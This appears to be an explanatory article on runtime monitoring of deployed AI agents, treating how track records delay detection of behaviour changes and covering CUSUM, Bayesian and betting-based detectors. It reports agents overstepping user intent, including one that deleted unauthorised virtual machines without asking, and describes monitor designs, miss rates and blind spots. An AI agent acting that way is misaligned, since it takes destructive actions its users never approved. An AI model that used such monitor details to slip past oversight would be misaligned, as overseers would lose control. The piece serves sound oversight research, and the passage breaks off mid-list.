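# Track record versus recent evidence in monitoring deployed AI agents

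## What does a monitor of a deployed AI agent see, and what must it decide?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions with tools, such as running code, editing files, sending messages or issuing refunds. Its mistakes are usually actions too, such as deleting the wrong file, so they can do harm without a person acting on them, unlike a chatbot's wrong answer. Companies that deploy agents therefore log their actions, and some also run a runtime monitor, which is a program, model or person that checks an agent's actions while the agent is in use and can raise an alarm.

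After a few weeks, the log holds thousands of actions, nearly all of them fine. If the agent then behaves badly for an afternoon, the monitor must decide whether that was a fluke and the long good history is still the best guide to the agent, or whether the agent has changed and the history no longer describes it.

Suppose an online shop's AI agent has issued 10,000 refunds and got 50 wrong, an error rate of 0.5%. Then something changes, such as a model update or a new returns policy that the agent misreads. From then on, 5% of its refunds are wrong, but nobody tells the monitor that anything has changed.

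### From a log entry to a mark

An entry in the refund agent's log might contain the customer's request, the tool calls (the commands the agent used to look up the order and send the money), the results of those calls, and the agent's closing message. For many recent models, it also contains the chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before it acts. If a customer complains about the amount or an employee reverses the payment, that correction enters the log days after the action it concerns. The newest part of the log therefore has the fewest corrections, even though a new problem would appear there first.

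The monitor reduces each entry to a mark. For refunds, a pass or fail is enough. A refund passes if it goes to the right customer, in the right amount, and within the shop's policy. Programming has no test this simple, so a monitor of coding agents may instead give a category and a severity score.

Designers differ on how much a monitor should read. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor for the company's coding agent, a second model that decides whether riskier actions may run. It sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The engineers removed the agent's own prose so that the agent could not persuade the monitor to make a bad decision, and they removed tool outputs because those can contain hostile instructions. Restoring both made the monitor perform worse on their test set. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., 2025) found that monitors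 with access to the chain of thought outperformed monitors that see only actions. The two findings don't quite contradict each other, because an agent's private reasoning and its prose for the user are different texts.

Whatever the monitor reads, some of its marks will be wrong. On 10,000 real tool calls from employees' sessions, Anthropic found that the monitor blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. On 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped what the user wanted, it let 17% through. (Fifty-two is not many. The true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.)

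Those rates come from coding. If they also applied to the refund agent, the monitor would fail about 0.8% of refunds when the true error rate was 0.5%, and roughly half of those fails would be the monitor's mistakes. After the true error rate rose to 5%, the monitor would fail about 4.5% of refunds, so a tenfold rise in errors would look like a five- or sixfold one. To keep the arithmetic simple, the rest of the example assumes the monitor marks every refund correctly.

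A person can also check an agent's actions, but may do it worse than an automated monitor. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the research vendor replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while the automated monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had less reason to care because the code was not their own, but the gap is very large.

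### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

OpenAI has built a monitor for its employees' coding agents, which can reach some of the company's internal systems. According to Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, the monitor uses GPT-5.4 Thinking to read the full conversation: the messages from user, developer and agent, the chain of thought, the tool calls and the tool outputs. As of March 2026, it reviewed each session within 30 minutes of the end, so it did not check actions before the agent took them. It gave suspicious behaviour a category and a severity level, and passed those cases to people.

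By then the system had run for five months over tens of millions of trajectories, each the full sequence of steps in one task. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them because employees were deliberately provoking the agents as a test. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behavior such as coherent scheming. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported separately. But Tarre notes that OpenAI cannot yet say with confidence how often the monitor misses something in real traffic, so incidents at the highest level may have gone undetected.

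OpenAI's later system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, describe a severity scale from 0 to 4 that is similar to the earlier levels but not strictly comparable. In the card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI defines level 3 as misaligned behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Level 4 requires that the behaviour belong to a broader misaligned plan. In one incident summarised by the monitor, a user had authorised the agent to delete three virtual machines. When the agent could not find them, it picked three others without asking, killed the processes running there and removed working copies of code.

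An agent's measured failure rate depends heavily on how severe a problem must be to count as a failure. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI had the new model and its predecessor redo the last step of 54,218 past coding tasks in simulation, then ran the monitor over the results. The new model drew 34 flags at level 3 or above, or 0.063%, compared with 73 for the predecessor. At levels 1 and 2, which cover problems like overstated confidence, the monitor flagged 13.6% of the new model's tasks. The same agent therefore has a failure rate of about one in seven or one in 1,600, depending on the threshold. Counting only the serious flags means that evidence accumulates slowly.

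In September 2026 OpenAI extended similar monitoring to outside customers who use Astra with tools (*Safety overview*, 2026). This version runs alongside the agent and can pause or end a conversation, though OpenAI warns that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes. Some requests also arrive without a lasting conversation identifier. The monitor can check each of these requests but cannot join them into a trajectory, so it has no track record of what came before.

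### Stopping an action and changing the standing trust

A monitor's marks inform two decisions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether to stop or review a particular action. The second is whether to change how much the agent is trusted overall, meaning its permissions and the share of its actions that someone reviews.

Suppose the refund agent is about to send $900 for a $90 order. The shop should block the refund despite the agent's 9,950 correct ones, because neither a good record nor a terrible week changes whether a particular refund is correct. Now suppose the shop is deciding whether to let the agent issue refunds above $200 without approval. That decision depends on how often the agent will err over the next few thousand refunds, and its past behaviour is most of the available evidence. The problem of weighing history against recent evidence arises mainly in this second kind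 of decision.

Earlier events can lead a monitor to misjudge a single action. Anthropic examined the dangerous actions its monitor had let through and found that in most cases the monitor had detected the danger. But it had wrongly treated something earlier in the session, such as the approval of a similar action, as the user's consent.

The two decisions can also move in opposite directions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* covers an Anthropic study of millions of interactions. Experienced users had more standing trust in the agent and let it run without approving each step more often than other users did, but they also interrupted it more often.

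People often give agents standing trust with little thought. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. This takes one click, and the permission can remain in place after the agent stops behaving well enough to justify it.

OpenAI adjusted its trust in an agent more deliberately in 2026. Its staff had limited access to a model that could work on its own for very long stretches, and the model did things that earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) recounts that the company paused access, built new tests from the failures, added a monitor that follows the whole trajectory, and then restored limited access. Checking single actions had not been enough, because steps that each looked acceptable could add up to an outcome nobody would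 have approved.

Some systems connect the two decisions. In Claude Code, three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, return control to a person. The first limit considers only the most recent actions, while the second counts blocks across the whole session. If the monitor wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, an agent that does nothing wrong will reach twenty blocks after about 5,000 checked actions. Three wrong blocks in a row would very rarely happen by chance, unless the agent keeps retrying the same harmless action.

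How much the shop already trusts the agent also affects how fast it gets new evidence. When it reviews every refund, it gets 200 new marks from 200 refunds. If it reviews only one in ten because the agent has a good record, it needs 2,000 refunds to get 200 marks, and at a 5% error rate the agent will have made about 100 wrong payments by then.

### The basic terms, and why errors are noisy

The refund agent's *track record* is its full log since deployment, which contains 10,000 actions and 50 errors. A *recent window* is only the latest part of that record, covering a fixed number of actions or a fixed length of time, such as the last 200 refunds. A *cumulative score* is a trust score that averages over the whole track record, giving the first refund the same weight as the latest. The *baseline* is the description of normal behaviour with which the monitor compares new behaviour, in this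 case an error rate of 0.5%.

The *change point* is the moment when behaviour shifts from one pattern to another. For the refund agent, it is action 10,001. Real agents have change points too. When OpenAI moved from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, level-3 actions became more frequent in both simulation and internal traffic, although OpenAI stresses that they stayed rare. Unlike OpenAI, which knew the date of the switch, the shop has to infer its change point from the errors.

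A *false alarm* is an alarm that goes off when the agent's behaviour has not changed. The term does not cover a mistake in marking a single refund. The *average run length* is the mean number of actions between false alarms while the behaviour is unchanged, and the *detection delay* is the number of actions between the change point and the alarm. A long run length and a short delay are both desirable, but improving one usually worsens the other. The statistical theory of detection is largely about how short the delay can be for a given average run length.

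Rare errors are hard to monitor because they arrive unevenly. At an error rate of 0.5%, a block of 200 refunds contains one error on average. If errors are independent, about 37% of such blocks contain none, 37% contain one, 18% contain two and 8% contain three or more. Across the 50 blocks in the agent's whole record, about 18 should contain no errors and about four should contain at least three, even if the agent never changed. Real errors also tend to cluster, since one misread rule can cause errors in a dozen refunds in an afternoon, and this makes the blocks even more uneven.

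Say the shop counts the errors in each block of 200 refunds and sounds the alarm if there are three or more. When nothing is wrong, it will get a false alarm about once every 2,500 refunds, which is the average run length. If the error rate jumps to 5% at the start of a block, the alarm will go off at the end of that block 99.8% of the time. The detection delay is then 200 refunds, during which the shop makes about ten wrong payments on average.

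A smaller increase is harder to detect than a tenfold jump. If the agent's error rate rose only from 0.5% to 1%, a typical block would contain two errors, and the healthy agent produces exactly two in nearly one block out of five.

So a monitor can misuse history in two ways. It can rely on an old record for too long, so that ten errors in the latest block barely change the error rate when averaged with 10,000 older refunds, and the agent keeps its permissions while it issues more wrong refunds. The monitor can also react to noise. Three errors land in one block by chance about once every 2,500 refunds, and the shop may then take permissions away from an agent that is working exactly as well as before.

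## When does a long good record delay the detection of a change?

Ten errors in the latest 200 refunds raise the refund agent's cumulative error rate only from 0.50% to 0.59%. If the shop waits for that rate to look alarming, it will take a long time to detect the change.

### The delay of a plain average

Suppose the agent has taken n actions at an error rate p₀, and the rate then jumps to p₁. After k further actions, the expected number of errors is np₀ + kp₁, out of n + k actions. The alarm goes off when the average reaches a threshold c somewhere between the two rates. Setting (np₀ + kp₁)/(n + k) equal to c and solving for k gives the delay:

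k = n(c − p₀)/(p₁ − c)

For the refund agent, n is 10,000, p₀ is 0.5% and p₁ is 5%. If the shop sets the threshold at 1%, the delay is 1,250 refunds, of which about 62 are wrong. These are expected values, so the actual alarm will come somewhat earlier or later. Counting errors in blocks of 200 would have detected the same change after 200 refunds and ten errors.

The delay is proportional to n, the number of past refunds. An agent with 1,000 past refunds trips the alarm after 125 more, while one with 100,000 trips it after 12,500 more and makes about 625 wrong payments before then.

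Researchers still design monitors around this kind of average, sometimes for good reasons. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that raises an alarm when a model's average error since deployment exceeds its earlier error by more than a fixed tolerance. In one test, a small language model answered benchmark questions, and from step 200 these included questions it could not answer. The true average crossed the limit 80 steps later, at step 280, but the monitor needed about 220 more steps to gather enough evidence for an alarm, which came at about step 500. By the formula, the same shift after 2,000 good steps would have taken about 800 steps just to push the average over the limit.

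Their stated aim is to detect persistent degradation rather than momentary lapses, which makes sense if an alarm means taking the model offline and retraining it. But this also changes what counts as a false alarm, because their guarantee limits the chance of an alarm while the average since deployment is within tolerance. After 1,000 refunds at a 5% error rate, the refund agent's average is only 0.91%. With a limit of 1%, an alarm then would count as false, even though the agent is making mistakes ten times as often as before.

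### Tightening the threshold as the record grows

At least part of the delay comes from a badly chosen threshold rather than from the average. After 10,000 refunds, a healthy agent's average hardly moves, so the shop could set the alarm much closer to 0.5%.

The usual measure is the standard error, √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n), which is how far chance typically moves the average from the true rate. For the refund agent it is 0.22 percentage points after 1,000 refunds, 0.07 after 10,000 and 0.02 after 100,000. Suppose the shop sets the threshold three standard errors above p₀.

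| Past refunds | Delay, threshold fixed at 1% | Threshold at three standard errors | Delay with that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 125 | 1.17% | about 175 |
| 10,000 | 1,250 | 0.71% | about 490 |
| 100,000 | 12,500 | 0.57% | about 1,500 |

The delay now grows roughly with the square root of n, so a record 100 times longer makes detection about nine times slower instead of 100 times slower. The delay still has no upper limit, because the new errors must stand out against the chance variation in the whole record to trigger the alarm. That takes about 7 surplus errors after 1,000 refunds, 21 after 10,000 and 67 after 100,000.

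For the shortest record, the tightened rule is slower than the fixed one because a 1% threshold is too low for a new agent. A healthy agent has about a 3% chance of making ten or more errors in its first 1,000 refunds, which would set off a false alarm. The same threshold is far too high for an agent with 100,000 refunds.

Gama, Medas and colleagues developed the Drift Detection Method for machine-learning classifiers in *Learning with Drift Detection*. It works much like the tightened rule. It tracks the running error rate and its standard error, and records the point at which their sum was lowest. It declares a change when the current sum exceeds the error rate at that point by three of that point's standard errors. It then drops the old record and relearns from recent examples. For the refund agent, if the low point falls just before the change, the method would detect the change after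 roughly 95, 300 or 980 refunds for the three record lengths. It is faster than the rule in the table because the current standard error counts towards the alarm, but a longer record slows it in the same way.

The original experiments could hardly have revealed this problem, because each stable stretch in the artificial datasets lasted only 1,000 examples. *Evaluating k-NN in the Classification of Data Streams with Concept Drift* (2022) describes how the method loses sensitivity over very long stable periods and then needs too many examples to detect a change. A successor, the Reactive Drift Detection Method, periodically discards the oldest data. According to *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), it detects more changes and does so earlier, but has more settings to get right. It also raises slightly more false alarms.

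A long record does not have to slow detection. In simulations reported in *Sequential Change Detection in the Presence of Unknown Parameters* (2013), a purpose-built change detector caught changes faster when they came after 100 observations than after 25. More past data gives a more precise baseline, which helps as long as the monitor does not average the new behaviour into it. CUSUM avoids that averaging. It keeps a running total of evidence for a change, which returns to zero when the evidence favours no change.

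### Bayesian scores have the same delay

A trust score may behave like an average even if its formula looks more sophisticated. A common choice is the Beta-Bernoulli model, which treats refunds as independent, each with the same unknown probability of error. A beta distribution describes the uncertainty about that probability. Its two parameters, *a* and *b*, work as if the shop had seen *a* errors and *b* correct refunds before the first real one. After *n* refunds with *e* errors, the model's best estimate of the error rate, called the posterior mean, is (*a* + *e*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*).

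If a and b are both 1, the refund agent's score after 10,000 refunds is 51/10,002, or 0.51%. After the jump to 5%, the score takes about 1,225 refunds to reach 1%, compared with 1,250 for the plain average, so the two imaginary refunds make almost no difference.

The model's uncertainty estimate doesn't help either. After 1,000 refunds at the new error rate of 5%, its 95% interval for the error rate runs from about 0.74% to 1.1%, which is narrow and far below the true rate.

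Both problems come from assuming that the error rate never changes. Under that assumption, only the totals matter, not the order of the marks, so fifty errors spread over a year produce the same score as fifty errors this morning.

When the assumption is true, though, equal weighting is the best choice. If the model, the returns policy and the mix of customers all stay the same, every mark is equally informative, and an equal-weight average has the smallest random error of any unbiased weighted average. The full record of 10,000 refunds gives the error rate with a standard error of 0.07 percentage points, while the last 200 give it with a standard error of 0.5 points, as large as the rate itself. A shop that wants to distinguish an agent with a 0.5% error rate from one with a 0.7% error rate needs the long record.

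*When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a controller that chooses among several candidate predictions for each batch of inputs and can request a few correct labels to see which candidate is doing best. It counts those labels with a version of the Beta-Bernoulli model that allows more than two outcomes. In a simulated stream that never changed, a controller that kept all its counts was right 72.2% of the time over the last 50 batches, without requesting any new labels. One that reset its counts with every batch was right 62.6% of the time and requested about 150 labels.

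The probabilities of two classes were then swapped halfway through. Accuracy with the full counts fell to 22.5%, compared with 67.7% for a version that repeatedly shrank its old counts by a tenth. The controller with full counts again bought no labels, because its old evidence made the choice look settled, so it collected no evidence of the change. Forcing it to buy at least one label per batch raised accuracy only to 27%, because the old counts still outweighed the new ones. A shop that has mostly stopped reviewing an established agent's work could likewise collect too few new marks and give too little weight to the ones it gets.

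Shrinking old counts also has a drawback, because it can require more labels. On a real image benchmark, it used 250 labels, compared with 144 when all the counts were kept in full, and accuracy was practically the same, at about 62.1%.

### A trust rule that shrinks every new signal

*SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a memory store that several AI agents share. Each agent has a trust score that starts at 1.0, and the system blocks an agent from writing or deleting once its score falls below 0.3. Good behaviour raises the score and bad behaviour lowers it, with base changes of, for example, +0.01 for a consistent write and −0.03 for flagged content. The system divides each base change by 1 + 0.01n, where n is the number of signals the agent has already received.

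For a new agent, the divisor is close to 1, and the system blocks it after about 27 flags in a row. For an agent with 10,000 past signals and a score of 1.0, the divisor is 101. Each flag then costs only 0.0003, and it takes about 2,650 of them to reach the block. In general the number is about 0.26 × (n + 100), so the delay grows in proportion to the record, just as it does for a plain average with a fixed threshold. And these are 2,650 flags with no good signals in between. (The refund agent's plain average would reach 1% after about 50 wrong refunds in a row.)

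That calculation assumes that trust cannot rise above 1. Bhardwaj states no cap for trust, but does cap a separate score, the system's confidence in what it has learned about the user, at 0.95. Without a cap, 10,000 good signals of +0.01 would raise trust to about 5.6, and the block would take around 49,000 flags. With a cap, a veteran agent and a new one can both have a trust score of 1.0, and the veteran's record shows only in how slowly its score falls.

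Bhardwaj uses the divisor for stability, so that early signals have the most effect and a long history prevents rapid swings. This is sensible if the flags are noisy, since a burst of mistaken flags should not lock out a good agent. Bhardwaj also makes the penalties larger than the rewards so that agents lose trust more easily than they gain it, but the divisor shrinks both equally. If every ordinary write earns +0.01, an agent's trust falls only if flags make up more than a quarter of its signals. An agent that starts getting 5% of its actions flagged would almost certainly never lose enough trust to be blocked, however short its record.

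The paper's own test doesn't show any of this. It used a different rule, the posterior mean of a beta distribution, and the misbehaving agent had only 100 good operations on record when it switched to bad ones. Its trust score fell from 0.902 to 0.249 over the next 100 operations, low enough for a block. Counting good and bad operations equally would have left the score at about 0.50, so the test presumably gave bad ones more weight. With equal counting and 10,000 good operations before the switch, the score would fall below 0.3 only after more than 23,000 bad ones.

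### Where the delay is longest

The refund examples so far all involve a tenfold jump in errors, which is easier to detect than a smaller rise. In the delay formula, the new error rate appears only in p₁ − c, its distance above the threshold, and the delay grows rapidly as that distance shrinks. With 10,000 past refunds and a fixed threshold of 1%, a rise from 0.5% to 1.5% takes 10,000 further refunds to detect, and a rise to 1.2% takes 25,000. If the rate rises only to 0.9%, the average will never reach the threshold, even though the agent is making nearly twice as many mistakes.

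A long good record delays detection more when all observations have equal weight, because old observations continue to count as much as new ones. *NEWMA* (2018) notes that giving recent observations more weight shortens the delay. Keeping only a window of recent observations helps less if the window is long, because most of the observations in it will at first predate the change, as *Adaptive Sequential Change Detection using Mixtures of Predictive Distributions* (2026) illustrates.

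A long good record delays detection most when the monitor weights all cases equally, the alarm threshold is fixed and the change is small. Suppose an agent has handled 100,000 refunds and its error rate then rises from 0.5% to 1.2%. With the threshold fixed at 1%, the alarm goes off after another 250,000 refunds, about 3,000 of them wrong. With a threshold three standard errors above the old rate, it would go off after about 10,600 refunds, about 127 of them wrong.

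## How do change-point detectors use the past without being slowed by it?

Change-point detectors keep the baseline separate from the evidence of a change. The refund agent's 10,000 old actions set the baseline at 0.5%. A separate counter tracks evidence that the agent has changed, and it stays near zero while nothing is wrong.

### From Shewhart's chart to CUSUM

In the 1920s Walter Shewhart gave factories a chart for detecting faults. An inspector plots each measurement on it and raises an alarm when one falls outside limits chosen beforehand. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, point out that the chart uses only the current measurement, which keeps it simple but can make it very slow to detect small changes.

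A chart of this kind could count the refund agent's errors in blocks of 200 refunds, with three errors as the limit. Five blocks in a row with two errors each would never trigger an alarm, although a healthy agent rarely makes ten errors in 1,000 refunds.

In 1954 E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence from past measurements instead of ignoring them. Page's test, CUSUM, keeps a single number S and updates it after every action:

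S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + log-likelihood ratio of action t)

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the new mark after the change divided by its probability under the baseline. Suppose the shop wants to catch a rise in the error rate from 0.5% to 5%. An error is ten times as probable after the change, so each one adds ln 10, or 2.30, to S. A correct refund is slightly less probable (95% against 99.5%), so each one subtracts 0.046. If S falls below zero, the monitor resets it to zero.

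A single error therefore raises S from zero to 2.30, and 50 correct refunds in a row bring it back to zero. At an error rate of 0.5%, the evidence from each refund averages −0.035, so S keeps returning to zero. At 5%, it averages +0.071, so S tends to rise.

The alarm goes off when S reaches a threshold b. Veeravalli and Banerjee show that the average run length before a false alarm is then at least e^b. To average at least 100,000 refunds between false alarms, the shop can set b to ln(100,000), or about 11.5. Five errors in a row reach that threshold, and so do eight errors spread over about 157 refunds.

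The mean detection delay is roughly b divided by the average gain per action after the change. That gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how easily two distributions can be told apart from data. For the refund agent, the delay is 11.5/0.071, or about 160 refunds, eight of them wrong. The formula does not include the length of the record, so the delay is the same after 1,000 good refunds as after 100,000.

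The floor at zero keeps a good record from delaying the alarm. Without it, 10,000 refunds with 50 errors would leave the sum at about −345, and after the change it would take about 5,000 more refunds to climb to 11.5. Veeravalli and Banerjee prove that, whatever the earlier record, the mean delay is longest when S is zero at the change point. If a stray error has recently raised S, the alarm comes sooner on average.

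The bound of 100,000 is very cautious here, since the actual average run length under the same assumptions is about 6 million refunds. A shop that trusts its model of the errors could lower the threshold to about 7.4, which gives one false alarm per 100,000 refunds and a mean delay of about 100 refunds. With a threshold of about 3.9, CUSUM would give a false alarm as often as the block rule, once every 2,500 refunds, but its mean delay would be about 50 refunds instead of 200.

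### In what sense CUSUM is the best detector

A fair comparison of detectors has to hold the average run length fixed. In 1971, Gary Lorden proposed comparing all detectors whose average run length is at least some number γ by their mean delay in the worst case, meaning the least favourable change point and the least favourable data before it. By this criterion, the best detector has the shortest worst-case delay.

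*Beyond boundaries* (2024), an account of Lorden's work, describes the first result of this kind, which is that the ratio of CUSUM's delay to the best possible delay approaches 1 as γ grows. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this criterion, not only in the limit. The guarantee is useful for a monitor with a long log because it holds "regardless of the behaviour" of the data before the change, as *Optimality of Non-Restarting CUSUM charts* (2012) puts it.

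The proof needs strong assumptions. The marks must be independent, their distributions before and after the change must be known, and the new behaviour must persist. The shop knows the distribution before the change fairly well from its record, but it usually has to guess the one after.

Some statisticians also find Lorden's worst case too pessimistic. Moustakides (2008), in *Sequential change detection revisited*, replies that the milder criteria assume the timing of the change doesn't depend on the data so far. Lorden's criterion also covers changes that the history triggers, which can easily happen with agents. If the shop raises the agent's refund limit from $200 to $1,000 because of 10,000 good refunds, the larger refunds may bring cases the agent handles badly.

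### When errors rise less than expected

CUSUM's main weakness is that someone has to choose in advance which new error rate to tune it for. Suppose the shop tunes it for 5% and the true rate rises only to 1%. Each refund then contributes −0.023 on average, so S keeps drifting back to zero even though the agent makes twice as many mistakes as before. The average contribution is negative at any new rate below about 2%. At 1%, a chance cluster of errors will eventually trigger an alarm, but this takes about 58,000 refunds on average.

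| Mean delay in refunds, threshold 11.5 | New rate is 1% | New rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM tuned for 1% | about 5,900 | about 385 |
| CUSUM tuned for 5% | about 58,000 | about 160 |

A badly tuned CUSUM can be slower than a plain average. With 10,000 past refunds and a threshold three standard errors above the baseline, the average would detect a rise to 1% after about 7,300 refunds. Tuning for the smallest rise that matters is safer, because the large rise still sets off the alarm within 400 refunds.

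The detector also needs an accurate baseline, which a long record helps the shop estimate. If the agent's healthy error rate is 1% but the shop has put it at 0.5%, the CUSUM tuned for 5% gives a false alarm about every 58,000 refunds instead of every 6 million.

A likelihood-ratio scan does not need the new rate in advance. After each refund, it goes through every possible change point. If there have been m refunds since that point, with e errors among them, the scan takes the observed rate r = e/m as the new rate and calculates the evidence for a change:

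e × ln(r/p₀) + (m − e) × ln((1 − r)/(1 − p₀))

The alarm depends on the highest score among all change points where r exceeds p₀. Ten errors in the last 200 refunds score 14.2, and sixty in the last 6,000 score 11.7, even though that is an error rate of only 1%. Without its floor, the CUSUM tuned for 5% would score those 6,000 refunds at −137.

Trying so many change points and rates makes a high score more likely by chance, so the scan needs a somewhat higher threshold for the same average run length. The higher threshold delays detection, but Lorden showed that the added delay becomes relatively small when false alarms are very rare, as the scan's delay approaches that of a CUSUM tuned to the true new rate.

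Computing time used to be the bigger obstacle. After 10,000 refunds there are 10,000 possible change points to check, and the total work grows with the square of the record's length. A shop could handle that much computation, but a platform that logs millions of actions could not. *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM Statistics* (Romano, Eckley and colleagues, 2021) introduced FOCuS, an algorithm that gets the exact result with far less work. It needs only about 15 simple evaluations to process the millionth observation, and an ordinary computer can process a million observations in under a second.

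FOCuS saves work by deleting change points that can never have the highest score. A change point just after an error always scores worse than one just before it, because it excludes that error from the evidence. More generally, for any assumed new rate, each later refund shifts the scores of all earlier change points by the same amount. If a change point scores lower than another at every possible rate, it always will, so the algorithm can delete it. *focus and focus-cpt* (Romano, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes software that handles pass-or-fail counts, works with a known or an unknown baseline, and can look for increases only.

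Romano and colleagues also simulated the effect of a long record. In their first test, a jump of one standard deviation followed 1,000 normal measurements. They then added 8,000 more normal measurements at the start. A plain cumulative statistic became much slower to detect the jump, while the scan performed as before.

### Betting against the baseline

Both CUSUM and the scan rely on a probability model of the marks. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, developed detectors that require much weaker assumptions and can be understood through a betting game.

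Suppose the monitor opens a new account with one dollar before every refund, and bets all the money in its accounts on the agent making errors. Each error multiplies the balances by 10, and each correct refund multiplies them by 0.955. At an error rate of 0.5% the bet is fair, because 0.005 × 10 + 0.995 × 0.955 is about 1. The accounts should then hold, on average, as much money as the monitor has put in, which is one dollar per refund.

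The alarm goes off when the accounts together hold $100,000. While the agent is healthy, the accounts hold on average no more than the monitor has paid in, so by the time of the alarm it must have paid in at least $100,000 on average. The average run length is therefore at least 100,000 refunds. An e-detector is any running total whose expected value, if nothing has changed, is at most the expected number of observations whenever monitoring stops.

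The multipliers 10 and 0.955 are the same likelihood ratios that CUSUM uses, and CUSUM's S is essentially the logarithm of the largest single account. But the betting guarantee holds even if the marks are not independent and the error rate varies, as long as the chance of an error on the next refund is at most 0.5%, whatever has happened so far. For example, the rate could be 0.2% on Mondays and 0.4% on Fridays.

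The method also works for scores that are not pass or fail. Shin and colleagues tried it on the points difference in each Cleveland Cavaliers basketball game. They assumed only that no game would end with a difference above 80 points and that the poor team of 2010–11 had a true average of −1 or worse. With the average run length set to at least 1,000 games, more than ten seasons, the detector found an improvement in early 2015, during LeBron James's first season back.

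These weak assumptions may make the threshold higher than necessary. A team with a trusted model can calculate that CUSUM needs a threshold of only 7.4, instead of the 11.5 it would have to keep without one.

E-detectors are also simple to adapt when the new error rate is unknown, because an average of several e-detectors is itself an e-detector. The shop could average three of them, tuned for 1%, 2% and 5%. The average must reach $100,000 once any one of them reaches $300,000, so the evidence needed rises from 11.5 to at most 12.6. If the new rate is 5%, the delay grows by at most 15 refunds. If it is 1%, the mean delay falls from about 58,000 refunds to about 6,500. According to the review *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), the number of detectors a good mixture needs depends on the threshold and on the size of the gap between old and new behaviour.

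An agent's written output is harder to monitor, because nobody knows in advance which feature of the text will change. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), the monitor chooses a new feature to bet on at every step, based on the data so far. The payoff of each bet is the difference between the feature's value in the new text and its average in a fixed baseline sample of earlier texts. On three real datasets, including records from an AI system that writes clinical notes, these adaptive monitors detected changes faster than monitors that used a fixed measure and had the same false-alarm level.

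In the experiments, as few as 30 earlier texts were enough to control false alarms. The mathematical guarantee holds only as the sample grows, so 30 may not be enough for other data. Still, a monitor with this design can be used long before an agent has taken 10,000 actions.

### How much a long record should count

CUSUM uses an agent's track record only to set the baseline. But an agent that has been stable for 100,000 actions should arguably require more evidence before an alarm than one that has been stable for 1,000, and Bayesian change detection provides a way to calculate how much more.

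Albert Shiryaev's version of the problem assumes a fixed chance ρ that the behaviour changes at any given step. The monitor keeps a probability p that the change has already happened, and updates it in two stages. First it allows for a change at the current step, which raises p to q = p + (1 − p)ρ. Then it takes account of the new mark, whose likelihood ratio L is 10 for an error and 0.955 for a correct refund:

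new p = qL/(qL + 1 − q)

Suppose the agent has made no errors for a long time and then makes several in a row. The probability that it has shifted to a 5% error rate depends on ρ as follows:

| Errors in a row | ρ = 1 in 10,000 | ρ = 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 1 | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 18% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 69% | 18% |
| 4 | 96% | 69% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 96% |

The right-hand column is the left-hand column shifted down one row. When the chance of change, ρ, is ten times lower, the monitor needs one more error to reach the same confidence. In general, the evidence needed includes the term ln(1/ρ), so dividing ρ by ten adds ln 10, or 2.30, which is the amount one error contributes.

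If an agent has gone n actions without a change, the shop can reasonably estimate ρ, the chance of a change per action, as about 1/n. A record ten times as long then lowers the estimate tenfold and justifies waiting for one more error. This takes about 32 extra refunds on average, because the correct refunds in between subtract a little evidence. With a plain average and a fixed threshold of 1%, the same tenfold increase, from 10,000 to 100,000 past refunds, adds 11,250 refunds to the delay. A long record should therefore make the shop wait longer, but by far less than a cumulative score does.

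Even this modest allowance is justified only if past stability is evidence of future stability. If the supplier replaces the underlying model every two months, the chance of a change depends on the supplier's schedule, and a year of good refunds on older models does not lower it. ρ should be high on the day of an update, however good the record is.

A similar logarithm appears if the shop wants a stricter guarantee, such as at most a 1% chance of ever getting a false alarm. Shin and colleagues note that a detector can provide this by giving smaller and smaller stakes to later starting points. The delay then typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the change, so it has no upper limit.

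Shiryaev's method can also reduce the number of reviews. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe a version that stops taking observations while p is below a lower threshold. During the pause, p rises slowly because a change could have happened unseen, and observations resume once p crosses the threshold. In simulations, this cut the observations before the change by more than half and kept the detection delay within 10% of the original method's. A shop that reviews fewer refunds as trust grows could use the same rule to guarantee that reviews never stop for good.

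Shiryaev's formula assumes that the new error rate is known. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, dropped that assumption and also allowed for any number of changes. Their method keeps a probability for every possible run length, which is the number of actions since the last change. For each new refund it goes through these steps:

1. For each run length, predict the new mark using only the refunds inside that run.
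2. Multiply the run's probability by how well it predicted the mark, and by the chance that no change occurred. The run is now one refund longer.
3. Add up the corresponding amounts for the case in which a change did occur, and give the total to a run length of zero.
4. Rescale the probabilities so that they sum to 1.

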